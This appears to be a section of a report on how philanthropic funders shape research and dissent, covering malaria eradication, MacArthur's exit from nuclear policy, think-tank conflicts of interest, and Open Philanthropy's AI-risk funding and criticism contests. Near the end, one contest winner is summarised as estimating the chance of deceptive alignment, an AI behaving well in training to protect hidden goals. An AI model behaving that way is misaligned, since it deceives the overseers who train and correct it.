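### Eradication against control

A larger disagreement was about what malaria research was for. Those who favour control want to keep illness and death down with bed nets, drugs and prompt treatment. Eradication means eliminating the disease worldwide, which an international campaign failed to do in the 1960s. In 2007 Bill and Melinda Gates called for another attempt.

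Controlling malaria and eradicating it require different science. A good vaccine for control stops a child from falling ill. Eradication can also make use of a vaccine that doesn't protect the person who receives it, as long as mosquitoes that bite that person can't pass the parasite on. The foundation heavily emphasized such a vaccine after 2007, according to KFF's *How Gates Foundation’s Goal To Eradicate Malaria Is Affecting Research*, a summary of Seattle Times reporting. It also sought a pill that would both cure malaria and block its spread. Scientists funded by the foundation drew up the research plan for eradication.

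The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Elimination of Malaria May Not Be Feasible, Experts Warn* (2008) reports that hardly any experts expected malaria to disappear within the next few decades, and Kochi thought the money would do more good if spent on mosquito nets.

Supporters of control could seek money for more nets from other sources. Governments and other donors had set up the Global Fund in 2001 to fight AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, and by 2008 the US government had its own $1.2 billion programme to reduce malaria in Africa. But money for nets doesn't pay scientists to study whether eradication is possible or to improve the tools of control. None of these accounts covers what happened to the scientists who doubted the new goal, so it is unclear whether they found research money elsewhere, changed subject or carried on with Gates grants.

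In some ways the foundation's agenda widened the field. Because eradication means ending every kind of malaria, scientists paid more attention to the form common in Asia and South America, which can lie dormant in the body and return. The foundation also gave $105 million to create the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington, which evaluates treatments and ranks health systems, as WHO does. The institute's director argued that WHO came under pressure from its member countries and that the world needed assessments free of that pressure. The institute gave governments a second opinion, although its independence from the Gates Foundation was open to question.

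WHO's strategy for 2016 to 2030 uses the phrase "accelerating toward elimination". An aim that most experts had doubted in 2008 had come much closer to being the official aim. The foundation may have persuaded people, new tools and falling case numbers may have persuaded them, or researchers may have adopted the goal that came with the money. Telling these explanations apart would require a record of what malaria scientists proposed, and chose not to propose, before and after 2007.

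### MacArthur's exit from nuclear policy

In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, Toma (2022) calculated from a database of grants that foundations gave about $47 million a year to work on nuclear issues, of which roughly $15 million came from MacArthur. MacArthur's share was therefore about 32%, less than half of Coefficient's share of AI risk funding. To replace it in full, the other foundations would have had to give 47% more. Some grantees depended on MacArthur far more than this average suggests, because it supported a number of organisations that had few other major donors. Toma, who has long worked with funders in the field, called MacArthur a "keystone".

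From 2015 to 2020 MacArthur ran its nuclear programme as a "Big Bet", a time-limited attempt to transform a field. It spent $100 million, mainly to end the production of material for nuclear weapons and to strengthen the treaties and institutions that restrain them. According to the foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*, evaluators reported in 2020 that grantees had done a lot to reduce nuclear risk. But the evaluators saw no clear path to the programme's targets of a stronger system of nuclear restraint by 2025 or an agreement on weapons material by 2030.

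The MacArthur Foundation told its grantees in February 2021 that it was leaving the nuclear field. Its board had decided to end the work by the end of 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*. John Tierney, who heads the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, told Inside Philanthropy in *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down* that he had not expected the decision and did not think anyone he knew in the field had either. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association thought it unrealistic to expect a breakthrough within five to ten years on a problem that governments had been discussing since the 1960s.

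Other foundations had left for similar reasons. *Civil Society and Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Onderco 2025), a study funded by Carnegie, reports that Ford and W. Alton Jones withdrew in the 1990s because they saw little chance of changing policy, and that Hewlett later left for lack of measurable progress. These donors seem to have left because success was slow and hard to measure, a problem for orthodox and heterodox grantees alike, rather than because grantees had reached unwelcome conclusions.

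### A closing programme that paid for dissent

The MacArthur Foundation spent about $30 million in the last three years of its nuclear grantmaking, and some of that money went to people who questioned deterrence theory, the field's central idea. The theory holds that nuclear weapons prevent war because any attacker would expect devastating retaliation. Nuclear-armed governments rely on it, and experts often take it for granted. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) gives the sums and the evaluators' ratings, on a scale of no, some, mixed and good progress.

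| Purpose | Money | Grantees | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the field's main organisations going | $12.8 million | 10 | Good |
| Bring in new people and organisations | $5.5 million | 13 | Mixed |
| Challenge deterrence theory | $4.3 million | 5 | Some |
| Limit the security risks of new nuclear power | $3.1 million | 5 | Some |

About 14% of the $30 million went to challenging deterrence theory, a third of what the established organisations received. The five grantees built a network of scholars from a wider range of backgrounds, began new projects and founded an organisation. They were still working on their research when the evaluation ended, and the evaluators thought two years was too short to produce much rigorous scholarship. Grantees and outside experts agreed that deterrence theory had not fundamentally changed. Opinion about it had become more polarised, and US policy was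 moving away from arms control towards a nuclear build-up.

Unlike most grantees, these scholars didn't risk losing a future grant by offending their funder, because MacArthur was leaving the field. Its exit also meant they couldn't rely on another MacArthur grant to continue the work.

Nearly half of the ten established organisations found at least some replacement money during the programme, but most worried about keeping up their usual work. Tierney's organisation expected to adjust without much trouble. People who had recently joined the field had less to fall back on, and a few grantees observed that women and people of colour among them were the first to leave as money ran short. The evaluators interviewed 68 people, about half of them grantees. They concluded that the programme had ended at a bad moment, even though MacArthur had hired them, which might have inclined them towards a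 somewhat favourable account.

Other donors filled part of the gap. Toma expected Longview to give about $10 million a year, which would leave the field some $5 million short. Carnegie Corporation, which describes itself as the largest philanthropic funder of nuclear security, has awarded about $180 million in the field since 1983. In April 2025 it led a group of donors that committed $10.2 million for research on nuclear risks, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025). The members planned to choose the grantees together. Most grants would be at least $500,000, and the fund could make about 20 of that size. Applying to a joint fund is easier than applying to several separate ones, but it leaves researchers with an unusual idea only one chance to get it funded.

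Opposition to deterrence survived in other forms. In 2017 the UN General Assembly adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, after a long campaign by disarmament groups and a few sympathetic governments. Onderco found that people connected with the campaign were delighted with their progress, while many American and western European arms control experts were disappointed with their own. The campaign's success shows that opposition to deterrence never depended on one or two American foundations, though it doesn't show that research critical of deterrence was thriving.

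### Think tanks paid by interested parties

Nuclear policy research has always had sources of money other than foundations. In late 2022 Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas, of the university Sciences Po in Paris, published a study of 45 top-ranked think tanks in foreign affairs and national security. All 45 acknowledged receiving money from companies that make nuclear arms, from governments whose security strategy relies on nuclear deterrence, or from both. Money from supporters of abolition was tiny by comparison, as Egeland and Pelopidas write in *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*.

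The 100% figure measures how widespread such funding is, not how much any think tank depends on it. Most of the 45 don't publish the exact size of their donations, and some get only a small part of their budget from these sources. According to the British campaign group CND, some of the British think tanks in the sample receive hundreds of thousands of pounds a year from arms companies. An earlier count in Responsible Statecraft's *How the nuclear weapons industry is dominating think tank research* (2021) found that almost all of 12 think tanks working on nuclear weapons took money from companies in the industry in 2020.

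Egeland and Pelopidas also interviewed analysts and people who award grants. Outright censorship was rare, though one analyst described how a major funder intervened and a whole project was dropped. Another said that an institute went bankrupt after the government of a country protected by an ally's nuclear weapons suddenly withdrew its money. He was sure the reasons were political. That account appears in Responsible Statecraft's *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks* (2023). The Quincy Institute, which publishes Responsible Statecraft, is itself a think tank and argues for a more restrained US foreign policy.

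Self-censorship was much more common. Most of the analysts admitted to it, and all considered it a serious problem for the field. They softened arguments or skipped whole topics to avoid offending current or possible funders, and several feared that bold proposals, especially for disarmament, would lose them funding. A grant manager at a company involved in making nuclear weapon systems had little interest in the research itself. The manager said the firm gave money to improve its brand, and hoped recipients would hesitate before saying anything harmful to it.

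Egeland and Pelopidas thought that a funder's choice of whom to support mattered more than censorship or self-censorship. Holman and Bruner modelled this selection effect for heart drugs. Interviews are a poor way to measure it because people who received no funding have usually left the field.

The interviews can't show how common self-censorship is among nuclear analysts, since people with a grievance may be more willing to talk. An analyst who admits to softening a report also can't know whether the funder would have objected to the original. All 45 think tanks in the sample take money from interested parties, so there is no comparison group without such money. Their support for deterrence might come from their funders, from years of working closely with officials, or from a sincere judgement that deterrence works.

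Only some of this evidence applies to foundations. Analysts are more afraid of losing a grant when it would be harder to replace, whether it comes from a foundation or an arms maker. But the direction of the bias is different. A weapons company loses business if governments disarm, while MacArthur paid its grantees to attack deterrence and lost nothing when they did. A foundation's stake is usually in its own strategy and reputation, as Kochi suspected when he wrote of the Gates Foundation's interest in seeing its data become policy. That is a weaker motive than profit, and a foundation's board can decide to resist it. Egeland and Pelopidas's study is therefore good evidence that dependence makes researchers cautious, but poor evidence of how cautious they would be with a philanthropic funder that says it wants to hear objections.

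Pelopidas's research programme also shows one way to fund work that offends a field's usual donors. It refuses money from both those with a stake in nuclear weapons and anti-nuclear activists. The European Research Council, a public body, funded the project.

### Who remains when a foundation leaves

A funder that dominates a field calls for different remedies than one that leaves it. Kochi wanted reviewers and policymakers independent of the Gates Foundation, but such people would have been little help to the nuclear groups, who wanted MacArthur to stay. A long final grant would have eased those groups' problem but done nothing about a donor who stayed and shaped the agenda. Having more donors could help with both problems, depending on who the other donors are.

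When MacArthur left nuclear policy, the field lost about a third of its foundation funding, but arms makers and defence ministries continued to fund it. A think tank that lost its MacArthur grant could keep its staff by accepting more money from these funders. The evaluators' summary does not name the donors who replaced MacArthur, so it does not show how many organisations did this.

AI risk research could face a similar problem. If Coefficient left, the two largest remaining funders, by 2026 estimates, would be Longview and the OpenAI Foundation. A researcher who thinks the leading companies should stop building more powerful AI may find Coefficient hard to convince, but the OpenAI Foundation would have a financial reason to refuse, because the work could lower the value of its stake in OpenAI.

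## Evidence of self-censorship and exclusion in AI risk work

In June 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding a handful of areas but kept all its main programmes, a smaller exit than MacArthur's. Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's staff and a grantee who had lost funding argued about the decision publicly, mostly on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Much AI risk research grew out of this movement. An earlier dispute on the same forum concerned an academic paper that criticised the field.

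The evidence from these disputes is strongest where the people who made a decision published a statement about it, which counts here as a document. Testimony, meaning someone's account of what they saw or heard, is weaker, especially when no one is named. Claims about motives, or about what researchers would otherwise have done, are inference.

### What Good Ventures dropped

The foundation wrote in *An update from Good Ventures* that the areas it was leaving made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one programme. Its leaders had too little time and energy to engage with so many causes. The foundation made the decision, not Open Philanthropy's staff, and it did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. Good Ventures had already told the grantees immediately affected, and Berger apologised to them for the "negative surprise".

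Neither organisation published a list of the areas. Outsiders compiled one from official remarks, Habryka's comments and grantees' accounts, several of which appear in a public thread, *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* (2024).

| Area | Evidence that Good Ventures would not fund it | Position after October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds | Document: Open Philanthropy's announcement | Open |
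| Some right-of-centre AI policy | Document: a staff member's statement | Wider range considered, case by case |
| Wild animals and farmed invertebrates | Testimony: several grantees | Not named in the reopening |
| The "rationality community" around LessWrong | Testimony from Habryka, supported by Moskovitz's comments | Not named in the reopening |
| Human genetic engineering and reproductive technology | Testimony: Habryka | Not named in the reopening |
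| Macrostrategy (large questions about humanity's long-run future) | Inference: Habryka's guess | Considered, case by case |

The 5% figure probably understates the effect on research because it covers only current grants. Berger described digital minds as an area his staff had been interested in exploring, so much of what Good Ventures ruled out there was future work.

Habryka also alleged that, under the policy, an organisation that did any work in one of these areas could lose funding for everything else it did, with occasional exceptions if the unwelcome part was very small. His examples were his own Lightcone, two educational programmes and some Czech groups, and he said that several Open Philanthropy staff had confirmed the rule to him. Moskovitz's comments support part of this. He wrote that he had begun by trying to "take a scalpel to the problem", but that his impressions when a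 grant was made had been a poor guide to how it turned out. Habryka is the only source for his further claim that other organisations received strong hints not to enter certain areas.

The animal welfare groups are outside AI risk research, but they gave the clearest accounts of trying to replace lost funding. The Shrimp Welfare Project had received 80–90% of its funding through Open Philanthropy. Another donor, The Navigation Fund, agreed to fill the gap until the end of 2026, giving the project about one extra year. Scientists studying insect welfare had replaced only part of their lost funding. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reported that it had probably also lost significant funding for work on digital sentience, though it called that estimate speculative. It had raised some replacement funds but had no long-term commitments.

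### Reputation, attention and the "chilling effect"

Habryka argued that Good Ventures had dropped work that might embarrass Moskovitz and Tuna or that looked "weird", whether or not it was valuable. Moskovitz replied that this was "basically right", but withdrew the reply because readers took him to be talking only about public relations.

Moskovitz's own explanation was broader. He wrote that every new area took some of his energy, and more when he wasn't convinced of its worth. One example was insect welfare, because he was not yet persuaded that it deserved money ahead of chickens, cows or pigs. He had deferred to others for a long time, "until it became too much". He also felt responsible for what his money paid for, and thought the rationalist habit of trying to judge ideas apart from their associations made room for people he loathed. He worried that work on digital minds would lead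 the public to think AI is dangerous only if it becomes conscious. But he thought digital minds deserved moral concern, and hoped another donor would fund the research.

The two accounts are closer than the heated exchange suggests. Moskovitz accepted that reputation was one concern among several, and Habryka later said he had never meant public relations alone. One commenter noticed that most of the recent bad press about effective altruism concerned work that Good Ventures was still funding, which fits poorly with the view that Good Ventures was simply avoiding bad press. A researcher would have trouble acting on either explanation. Good Ventures had said it was not judging the value of the work, so better results might not have restored the funding.

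The missing list made this worse. Moskovitz declined to explain individual decisions because, in his experience, details gave critics more to attack, and he would "choose to be less legible instead". That is understandable, but a researcher who doesn't know where the boundary lies has reason to stay well away from it. Habryka claimed in a podcast interview that the same problem existed inside Open Philanthropy, where staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions and so proposed only projects that looked obviously safe.

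Moskovitz partly agreed. "There is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions," he wrote, adding that this had not been his aim and that he would try to reduce it. In context, he was referring to people who worked at Open Philanthropy, though the remark could easily be mistaken for an admission that AI risk researchers were afraid to speak. He explained that he did not work from the organization's office and was relying on Habryka's sense of what its staff felt. The remark therefore shows that he found Habryka's account credible, but it adds no independent observation. It also supports the narrower claim that advisers may hold back proposals they expect the donor to dislike.

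### Muehlhauser's defence

In November 2024 Luke Muehlhauser, the head of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance and policy, replied in *lukeprog's Quick takes* to what he called misconceptions about its work. He wrote that Open Philanthropy, like most funders, turned down the vast majority of the opportunities it came across. He added that people could not tell from a refusal why a project had been turned down, and that most of the guesses he had seen were wrong. Often, he wrote, his team thought a project was good but had other priorities that quarter, or believed that another donor would suit it better.

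In a later comment, Muehlhauser listed ordinary reasons why a group his organisation admires may still be short of money. The group may be trying to find other donors, whose money is scarcer. Its extra work may be useful but fall below the standard for a grant, or staff may not have had time to look at its latest plans. These reasons are plausible for a funder with few staff and many applicants, so a list of rejected dissenters would prove little. But applicants who don't know why they were refused can't rule out that it was because of their views.

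Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people despite fundamental disagreements, including some who doubted that AI could cause a global catastrophe at all. Its grantees often argued for conflicting policies, including some that nearly all the leading AI companies seemed to oppose. He thought that the companies were creating enormous risks and that grantees criticised them too rarely. When some readers doubted that such criticism was common, he posted examples that a colleague had collected. Two of them involved journalists whose publication Open Philanthropy had never funded, and he corrected the error.

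This is good evidence that a grantee can disagree with Open Philanthropy and keep a grant, but weaker evidence that heterodox research gets funded, because a grantee's opinions may have nothing to do with the funded work. Someone who doubts that AI could cause a catastrophe might receive money to study computer security, and would count among the hundreds without producing any heterodox research. A list of grants made to test or dispute the funder's premises would be better evidence than a count of people.

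The only specific restriction the parties discussed was on right-of-centre policy work. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had said some time earlier that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI. He rejected Habryka's wider claim that it avoided anything even slightly right of centre, and said that his team regularly recommended such work to other donors. He said that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available, but that in years of searching his team had found only a few opportunities that met its standard.

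### Habryka's answer

Habryka thought the statement was technically careful but misleading in effect. He believed most readers would have concluded from it that Good Ventures was not strongly reluctant to fund the political right, when further questions showed that it was. He also thought Open Philanthropy's willingness to fund its own critics mattered less than it appeared to. His best guess was that publicly criticizing Good Ventures or Moskovitz would hurt an applicant's chances more than criticizing Open Philanthropy, but he gave no example of this happening.

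Habryka and Muehlhauser also disagreed about how much donors other than Good Ventures mattered. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures supplied at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, which left little money for applicants Good Ventures would not fund. Muehlhauser replied that this was untrue, especially for his own team. Habryka allowed that Good Ventures' share might be substantially lower for that team.

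Much of the difference comes from which donations are counted. By Habryka's figures, Good Ventures gave about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. For other donors to make up 5% of the total, they would have had to give about $32 million because of Open Philanthropy's advice. Muehlhauser said that his side of the organisation had helped move "tens of millions" from other donors to work on catastrophic risks in the past year, which could be enough to reach 5%. Habryka wanted to leave out money that those donors would have given anyway, but nobody published a figure for that. By 2025, about a fifth of the money Coefficient directed came from other donors, so 95% was clearly too high an estimate of Good Ventures' share for the organisation as a whole.

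The shortage of right-of-centre proposals is harder to interpret. Muehlhauser took it as a sign that money was not the obstacle. Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy rarely met the people who could do such work, partly because of its own earlier choices. If founders had heard that the largest donor didn't want right-of-centre projects, few would have started any, and Muehlhauser's team would have found few to fund. The team would also have found few if most conservatives had never been interested in AI catastrophe. Muehlhauser noted that most people in AI governance were left of centre, whether or not Open Philanthropy funded them.

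The counterexamples in the public thread on lost funding are inconclusive. Open Philanthropy made three grants for immigration work to the Niskanen Center, which began as an offshoot of the libertarian movement, and in 2021 it supported a criminal justice programme at the American Conservative Union. These grants refute the claim that it never funded the right, but none was for AI risk work, and at least one came well before Good Ventures changed its policy.

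### The reopening of October 2025

Sixteen months after the withdrawal, Berger announced that Good Ventures was again open to funding work on digital minds and more right-of-centre AI policy. It would also consider a couple of smaller areas, such as macrostrategy, case by case. He did not think this was a huge change in practice, because other donors were by then funding more of what his staff recommended.

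The announcement says the foundation is becoming open to a wider range of proposals, so it must have been open to a narrower range before, and researchers who had avoided these subjects were responding to a real restriction. Berger's mention of macrostrategy also supports Habryka's guess about an area that neither organisation had publicly listed. The reversal counts against the harsher view that excluded subjects stay excluded.

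A researcher who gave up a project on digital minds in the summer of 2024 and needed a salary would have had to find other work for more than a year, with no sign that the policy would change. Deciding "case by case" leaves some of that uncertainty, because applicants still can't tell from a published rule whether a proposal has a chance.

### The dispute over "Democratising Risk"

The other testimony predates the withdrawal by more than two years and concerns fear of funders in general. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that existing methods of studying human extinction and similar catastrophes were not yet adequate and might increase the danger. They especially criticised what they called the techno-utopian approach, which they considered the most influential in the field.

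In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer described what happened before she and Kemp published their paper. It went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom the pair had approached expecting them to be sceptical. Many reviewers argued with it in good faith. Others accused Cremer and Kemp of bad intentions, and some tried to stop its publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Senior scholars told the pair privately that criticising the movement's central figures could lose them funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Other people thanked them but did not want their names connected with the paper. Cremer and Kemp considered publishing anonymously but decided against it.

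Cremer wrote of the fears, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted." In a later comment, she said that she and Kemp had asked the worried scholars for evidence and found their answers unconvincing. She added that her own experience of Open Philanthropy's staff suggested the opposite of what the scholars feared.

Funders replied in the same discussion. One grantmaker wrote that he would not hold such criticisms against the authors or their institutions in any decision he made. A member of Open Philanthropy's staff said that whoever had predicted the organization would be angry did not speak for it. The head of EA Funds, which makes grants within the movement, expressed interest in paying for critiques, and another leading figure offered to look for money for in-depth critical work within about a month. These public commitments make open retaliation more embarrassing, but they can't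 show how the same people would act if they privately judged a critic's work to be poor.

A commenter about to join Open Philanthropy argued that fears of losing funding over the paper made little sense. One of the two authors worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which had dozens of researchers and received steady Open Philanthropy grants, and the commenter found it hard to imagine the funder cutting those grants over a single paper. The other worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which did not appear in Open Philanthropy's grant records, so there was nothing to cut. After three years at another of the movement's organisations, the commenter had looked for a clear case of retaliation and never found one.

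Some of the hostility may also have been a response to the paper itself. One critical reader found it far too broad and thought it asserted several of its main points without arguing for them. Cremer reported that the best predictor of a harsh review was how strongly the reviewer identified with effective altruism. This could reflect loyalty, or the people who knew the criticised ideas best could have been the quickest to spot mistakes. Her account includes neither the number of harsh reviewers nor copies of the reviews.

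The strongest evidence in the dispute is about the people between the funder and the critic. Senior researchers often influence whether a junior colleague is hired or funded. If they believe a donor punishes criticism, they may discourage it to protect an institution, even when the donor would have done nothing. Cremer herself said that Open Philanthropy might be acting "perfectly fine" while people lower in the hierarchy acted as if it would not. A funder's promise to tolerate critics may therefore not help a junior researcher whose supervisor doesn't believe it.

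### Who feels able to criticise whom

Ozzie Gooen, who works on ways to evaluate projects meant to improve the long-term future, tried in 2023 to describe these fears across the movement. He noticed that people criticised global health charities fairly freely. GiveWell, for example, had begun by assessing organisations whose leaders it did not know. In work on AI and the distant future, evaluators go to the same conferences as the people they might evaluate and are often friends with them. Researchers argued candidly about technical approaches to AI safety but rarely published negative assessments of one another's organisations.

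People seemed most nervous about funders and top leaders. Gooen wrote that there were only a few funders and their opinions seemed highly correlated, so upsetting one could feel like a lifetime ban from nearly every senior position in the movement. Funders made him nervous even though he knew many of them personally and had worked on funding himself. Funders were also afraid to criticise projects in public, because doing so looked like bullying. They seldom did it and instead declined to fund the project, which left applicants guessing why.

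Gooen illustrated the calculation an employee might make by asking whether an honest criticism is worth a 3% chance of resentment. Many people would accept those odds for a single remark. But someone who makes ten criticisms, each with an independent 3% chance of alienating the same funder, has a 26% chance of alienating it at least once. Regular critics may therefore have good reason to be more careful than occasional ones, even if the funder nearly always takes criticism well.

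Gooen relied on conversations, introspection and management books, and called his quick Twitter polls "obviously very biased". Other people reported mixed experiences. A blogger at Ineffective Altruism said the movement regularly invited them to speak at its events and was more open than many other educated communities, though they also reported occasional fear. A philosopher who had often criticised parts of the movement knew many people who doubted longtermism but had concluded that it wasn't smart to say so, which he considered rational. He warned that leaders who often hear objections from colleagues may assume that everyone feels equally free to object, when people with deeper disagreements have kept quiet.

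### Money for work towards a halt

People who want to halt AI development challenge the funders' strategy more directly than most other dissenters. Muehlhauser has encouraged them to speak, writing that those who think superintelligence would kill everyone should argue their case "loudly and repeatedly" because a lack of political will was the greatest barrier to reducing the risk. He also regarded public argument as a small part of what was needed, and credited most concrete progress to dozens of people working for years, mostly behind the scenes.

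By his description, most of Open Philanthropy's AI funding as of late 2024 paid for training people and for basic knowledge, not for campaigns in favour of particular measures. A group campaigning for a halt would have fallen outside what most of the money supported, even if nobody objected to its conclusion. Habryka guessed that most broad public communication about AI had no chance of funding unless it closely matched Open Philanthropy's goals. Muehlhauser's encouragement makes an outright ban on such work less likely, but does not mean the work was funded.

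Tallinn's money is the clearest alternative, though most of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for MIRI in 2025 depended on matching gifts. Muehlhauser's later comment also covered this fund's choices. He was not familiar with many of its latest grantees, and suspected that several were groups his organisation liked and already supported. He had specific information about some others that made him doubtful. He named none of them, so readers can't tell from his comment whether Coefficient's doubts had anything to do with support for a halt.

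Critics of a particular AI company have another reason to seek funding elsewhere. Muehlhauser acknowledged that some organisations may prefer donors without Good Ventures' and Open Philanthropy's past or present connections to AI companies. Tallinn may not suit these critics either, if Chen's suspicion about his fortune is right.

Open hostility to the main funder has not always prevented critics from receiving the donor's money later. In the best-documented case involving a severe critic, Habryka told Moskovitz in the 2024 exchange that the combined grants of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were "quite bad for the world", and two years later Moskovitz gave to Habryka's Lightcone Commons. But Habryka already ran a well-known organisation and could argue with Moskovitz directly, which a doctoral student with the same opinion could not.

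### Projects that nobody proposed

A funder has nothing to reject if a researcher drops an idea before writing it down or a supervisor advises against it. Staff at the adviser, Coefficient, may also decide not to investigate a grant that they expect the donor to refuse. The near-perfect approval rate at the last step of Coefficient's process therefore doesn't show how many promising ideas staff dropped earlier.

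Gooen suggested asking people on the periphery, who have the most to lose or the least to gain by speaking. That would reach some people whom interviews with current grantees miss. But they could report only the projects they remember giving up, and someone who learned early which questions get funded may never have thought of the others.

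## Prizes and grants for criticism

A funder worried that people don't dare to raise objections can offer to pay for them. Four organisations in or near the AI risk field tried this with contests in 2022 and 2023. In each contest, the organisers chose the question, judges and prizes in advance, and critics then worked at their own expense. After the judges picked the winners, whoever controlled the grants decided whether to change anything. Grants fund research before anyone knows what it will find, whereas prizes are paid afterwards, usually to only a few of the people who did the work.

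| Contest | Judges | Entries | Entries paid | Prize money | Average per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA Criticism and Red Teaming Contest, 2022 | Named panel, mostly from within effective altruism | 341 | 31 | $120,000 | $352 |
| Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize, 2022 | The fund, with superforecasters as a check | Cancelled | – | – | – |
| GiveWell's Change Our Mind Contest, 2022 | GiveWell | 49 | 49 | $99,500 | $2,031 |
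| Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest, 2023 | Anonymous panel of its own staff | 135 | 6 | $225,000 | $1,667 |

### The Future Fund puts a price on its own beliefs

The Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, made by far the largest offer. In September 2022, Beckstead's *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* listed three beliefs about artificial general intelligence (AGI) that mattered to the fund's AI grants, with Beckstead's own probability for each. The fund took AGI to mean roughly AI that could do any person's job for $25 an hour or less. It offered $500,000 for a published analysis that moved one of the probabilities far enough, and up to $1.5 million for larger shifts.

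| Proposition | Beckstead's probability | Moving it this far earned $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% |
| AGI arrives by January 2100 | 60% | 30% |
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humans lose control of it, with extinction or a comparable catastrophe | 15% | 7% or 35% |

The fund had said in advance what would count as a change of mind, so it could not easily praise a critic and carry on as before. But the fund would still decide whether its mind had changed, and Beckstead acknowledged that entrants could reasonably doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars in the area would admit a mistake. So the forecasting company Good Judgment was to choose a jury of superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, to read some of the most popular entries and name anyone they would have rewarded.

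The fund acknowledged in its announcement that it might be right about the danger but working on the wrong parts of it. Readers soon pointed out that no prize covered that argument. One reader added that a tenfold error in the expected cost of making AI safe would affect grants as much as a tenfold error in the risk, and would be easier to demonstrate. Beckstead replied that the fund had started with questions it could judge fairly cleanly.

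FTX filed for bankruptcy that November, and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably never be paid and suggested that entrants save their work for a contest at Open Philanthropy. People who had been writing for weeks had no contract or claim to wages, a risk anyone who works for a prize accepts.

### Open Philanthropy asks its own staff

Open Philanthropy (2022) took over the idea, partly so that this work would not go to waste, but with a smaller prize pool and different judges. Its top prizes were $50,000, compared with the Future Fund's $500,000. Open Philanthropy (2023) invited essays on either the probability of AGI by 2043 or the probability of an existential catastrophe from loss of control if AGI came by 2070. Two-thirds of an essay's score depended on how far it changed a judge's beliefs, and one-third on how well it clarified the concepts.

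The two questions left out much of the dissent from the main funders' AI risk strategy. People who expect AI to spread slowly could enter, and so could people who think catastrophe is nearly certain. But neither question was about what anyone should do, so essays against working with AI companies or in favour of a halt did not fit naturally. Neither did essays on Thorstad's objection to longtermism or the moral status of digital minds.

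Thorstad asked the organisers to add judges whose views better represented the wider field, since Open Philanthropy's views on AI were "quite strong and niche". The organisers replied that they had considered outside judges but decided against them because they wanted entries to change their own thinking, and an outsider would find it harder to represent their point of view. They also admitted they worried about groupthink. They expected most entries to come from people who already shared their outlook, and feared they might miss an excellent point written in an unfamiliar academic style.

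Several readers defended the decision. One argued that Open Philanthropy was the best judge of what it found informative, and that almost no organisation would let a board of outsiders overrule it on a main area of work. Another commenter replied that a funder isn't always right about which arguments are compelling. This commenter wrote that a foundation prize meant to advance a science would normally have one or two staff members on a panel of independent experts, and would give entrants at least six months and room for a full-length paper. Open Philanthropy had warned that it would find essays over 5,000 words harder to engage with.

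The staff panel makes sense if the aim is to inform the staff. It offers less to heterodox researchers, because judges who share a blind spot may mistake an essay that exposes it for a bad one. The Future Fund's jury was a workable compromise between the two positions, because a critic could have won a prize without persuading the funder, which would still have controlled its grants.

Most of the winning essays were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges were. Schukraft, in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, listed the six:

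- Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years ($50,000).
- Quintin Pope argued that human evolution is no evidence for a "sharp left turn", a sudden leap in AI's abilities that safety methods fail to survive ($50,000).
- David Wheaton put the default chance of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well in training to protect hidden goals, below 1% ($37,500).
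- Zach Freitas-Groff estimated the risk of an AI takeover from the record of comparable events ($37,500).
- Michael Cohen argued that AI trained only to imitate people is probably safe from an existential point of view ($25,000).
- Alex Bates argued that forecasts of AI risk mishandle uncertainty about their own inputs ($25,000).

Schukraft warned that the judges did not endorse every argument and that another panel might reasonably have chosen other winners. When a reader asked how much the essays had changed Open Philanthropy's views, Schukraft replied that they had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". The contest had sought the best challenges to the funder's outlook, so sceptical winners were to be expected. Readers also asked which arguments had moved which judges, but Schukraft replied without giving examples.

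Even a real effect would have been hard to detect. Before the contest, the judges' estimates of the probability of catastrophe, given AGI, ranged from about 5% to about 50%. An essay that halved one judge's estimate would have made less difference than the choice of judge. No published rule connected these estimates to grants, so outsiders could not have traced a judge's change of mind to a change in funding.

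On the same day, Open Philanthropy announced a separate prize of $75,000 for the Forecasting Research Institute. In 2022 the institute had run a tournament in which superforecasters and experts debated and estimated the chance of human extinction. Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's AI worldview. Open Philanthropy had not paid for the tournament, but in December 2022, after the tournament ended, it recommended two grants to the institute totalling $6.3 million over three years. Those grants were worth 28 times the whole contest and could pay salaries. The institute later ran a joint study of AI risk with people on both sides of the dispute.

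### A movement judges criticism of itself

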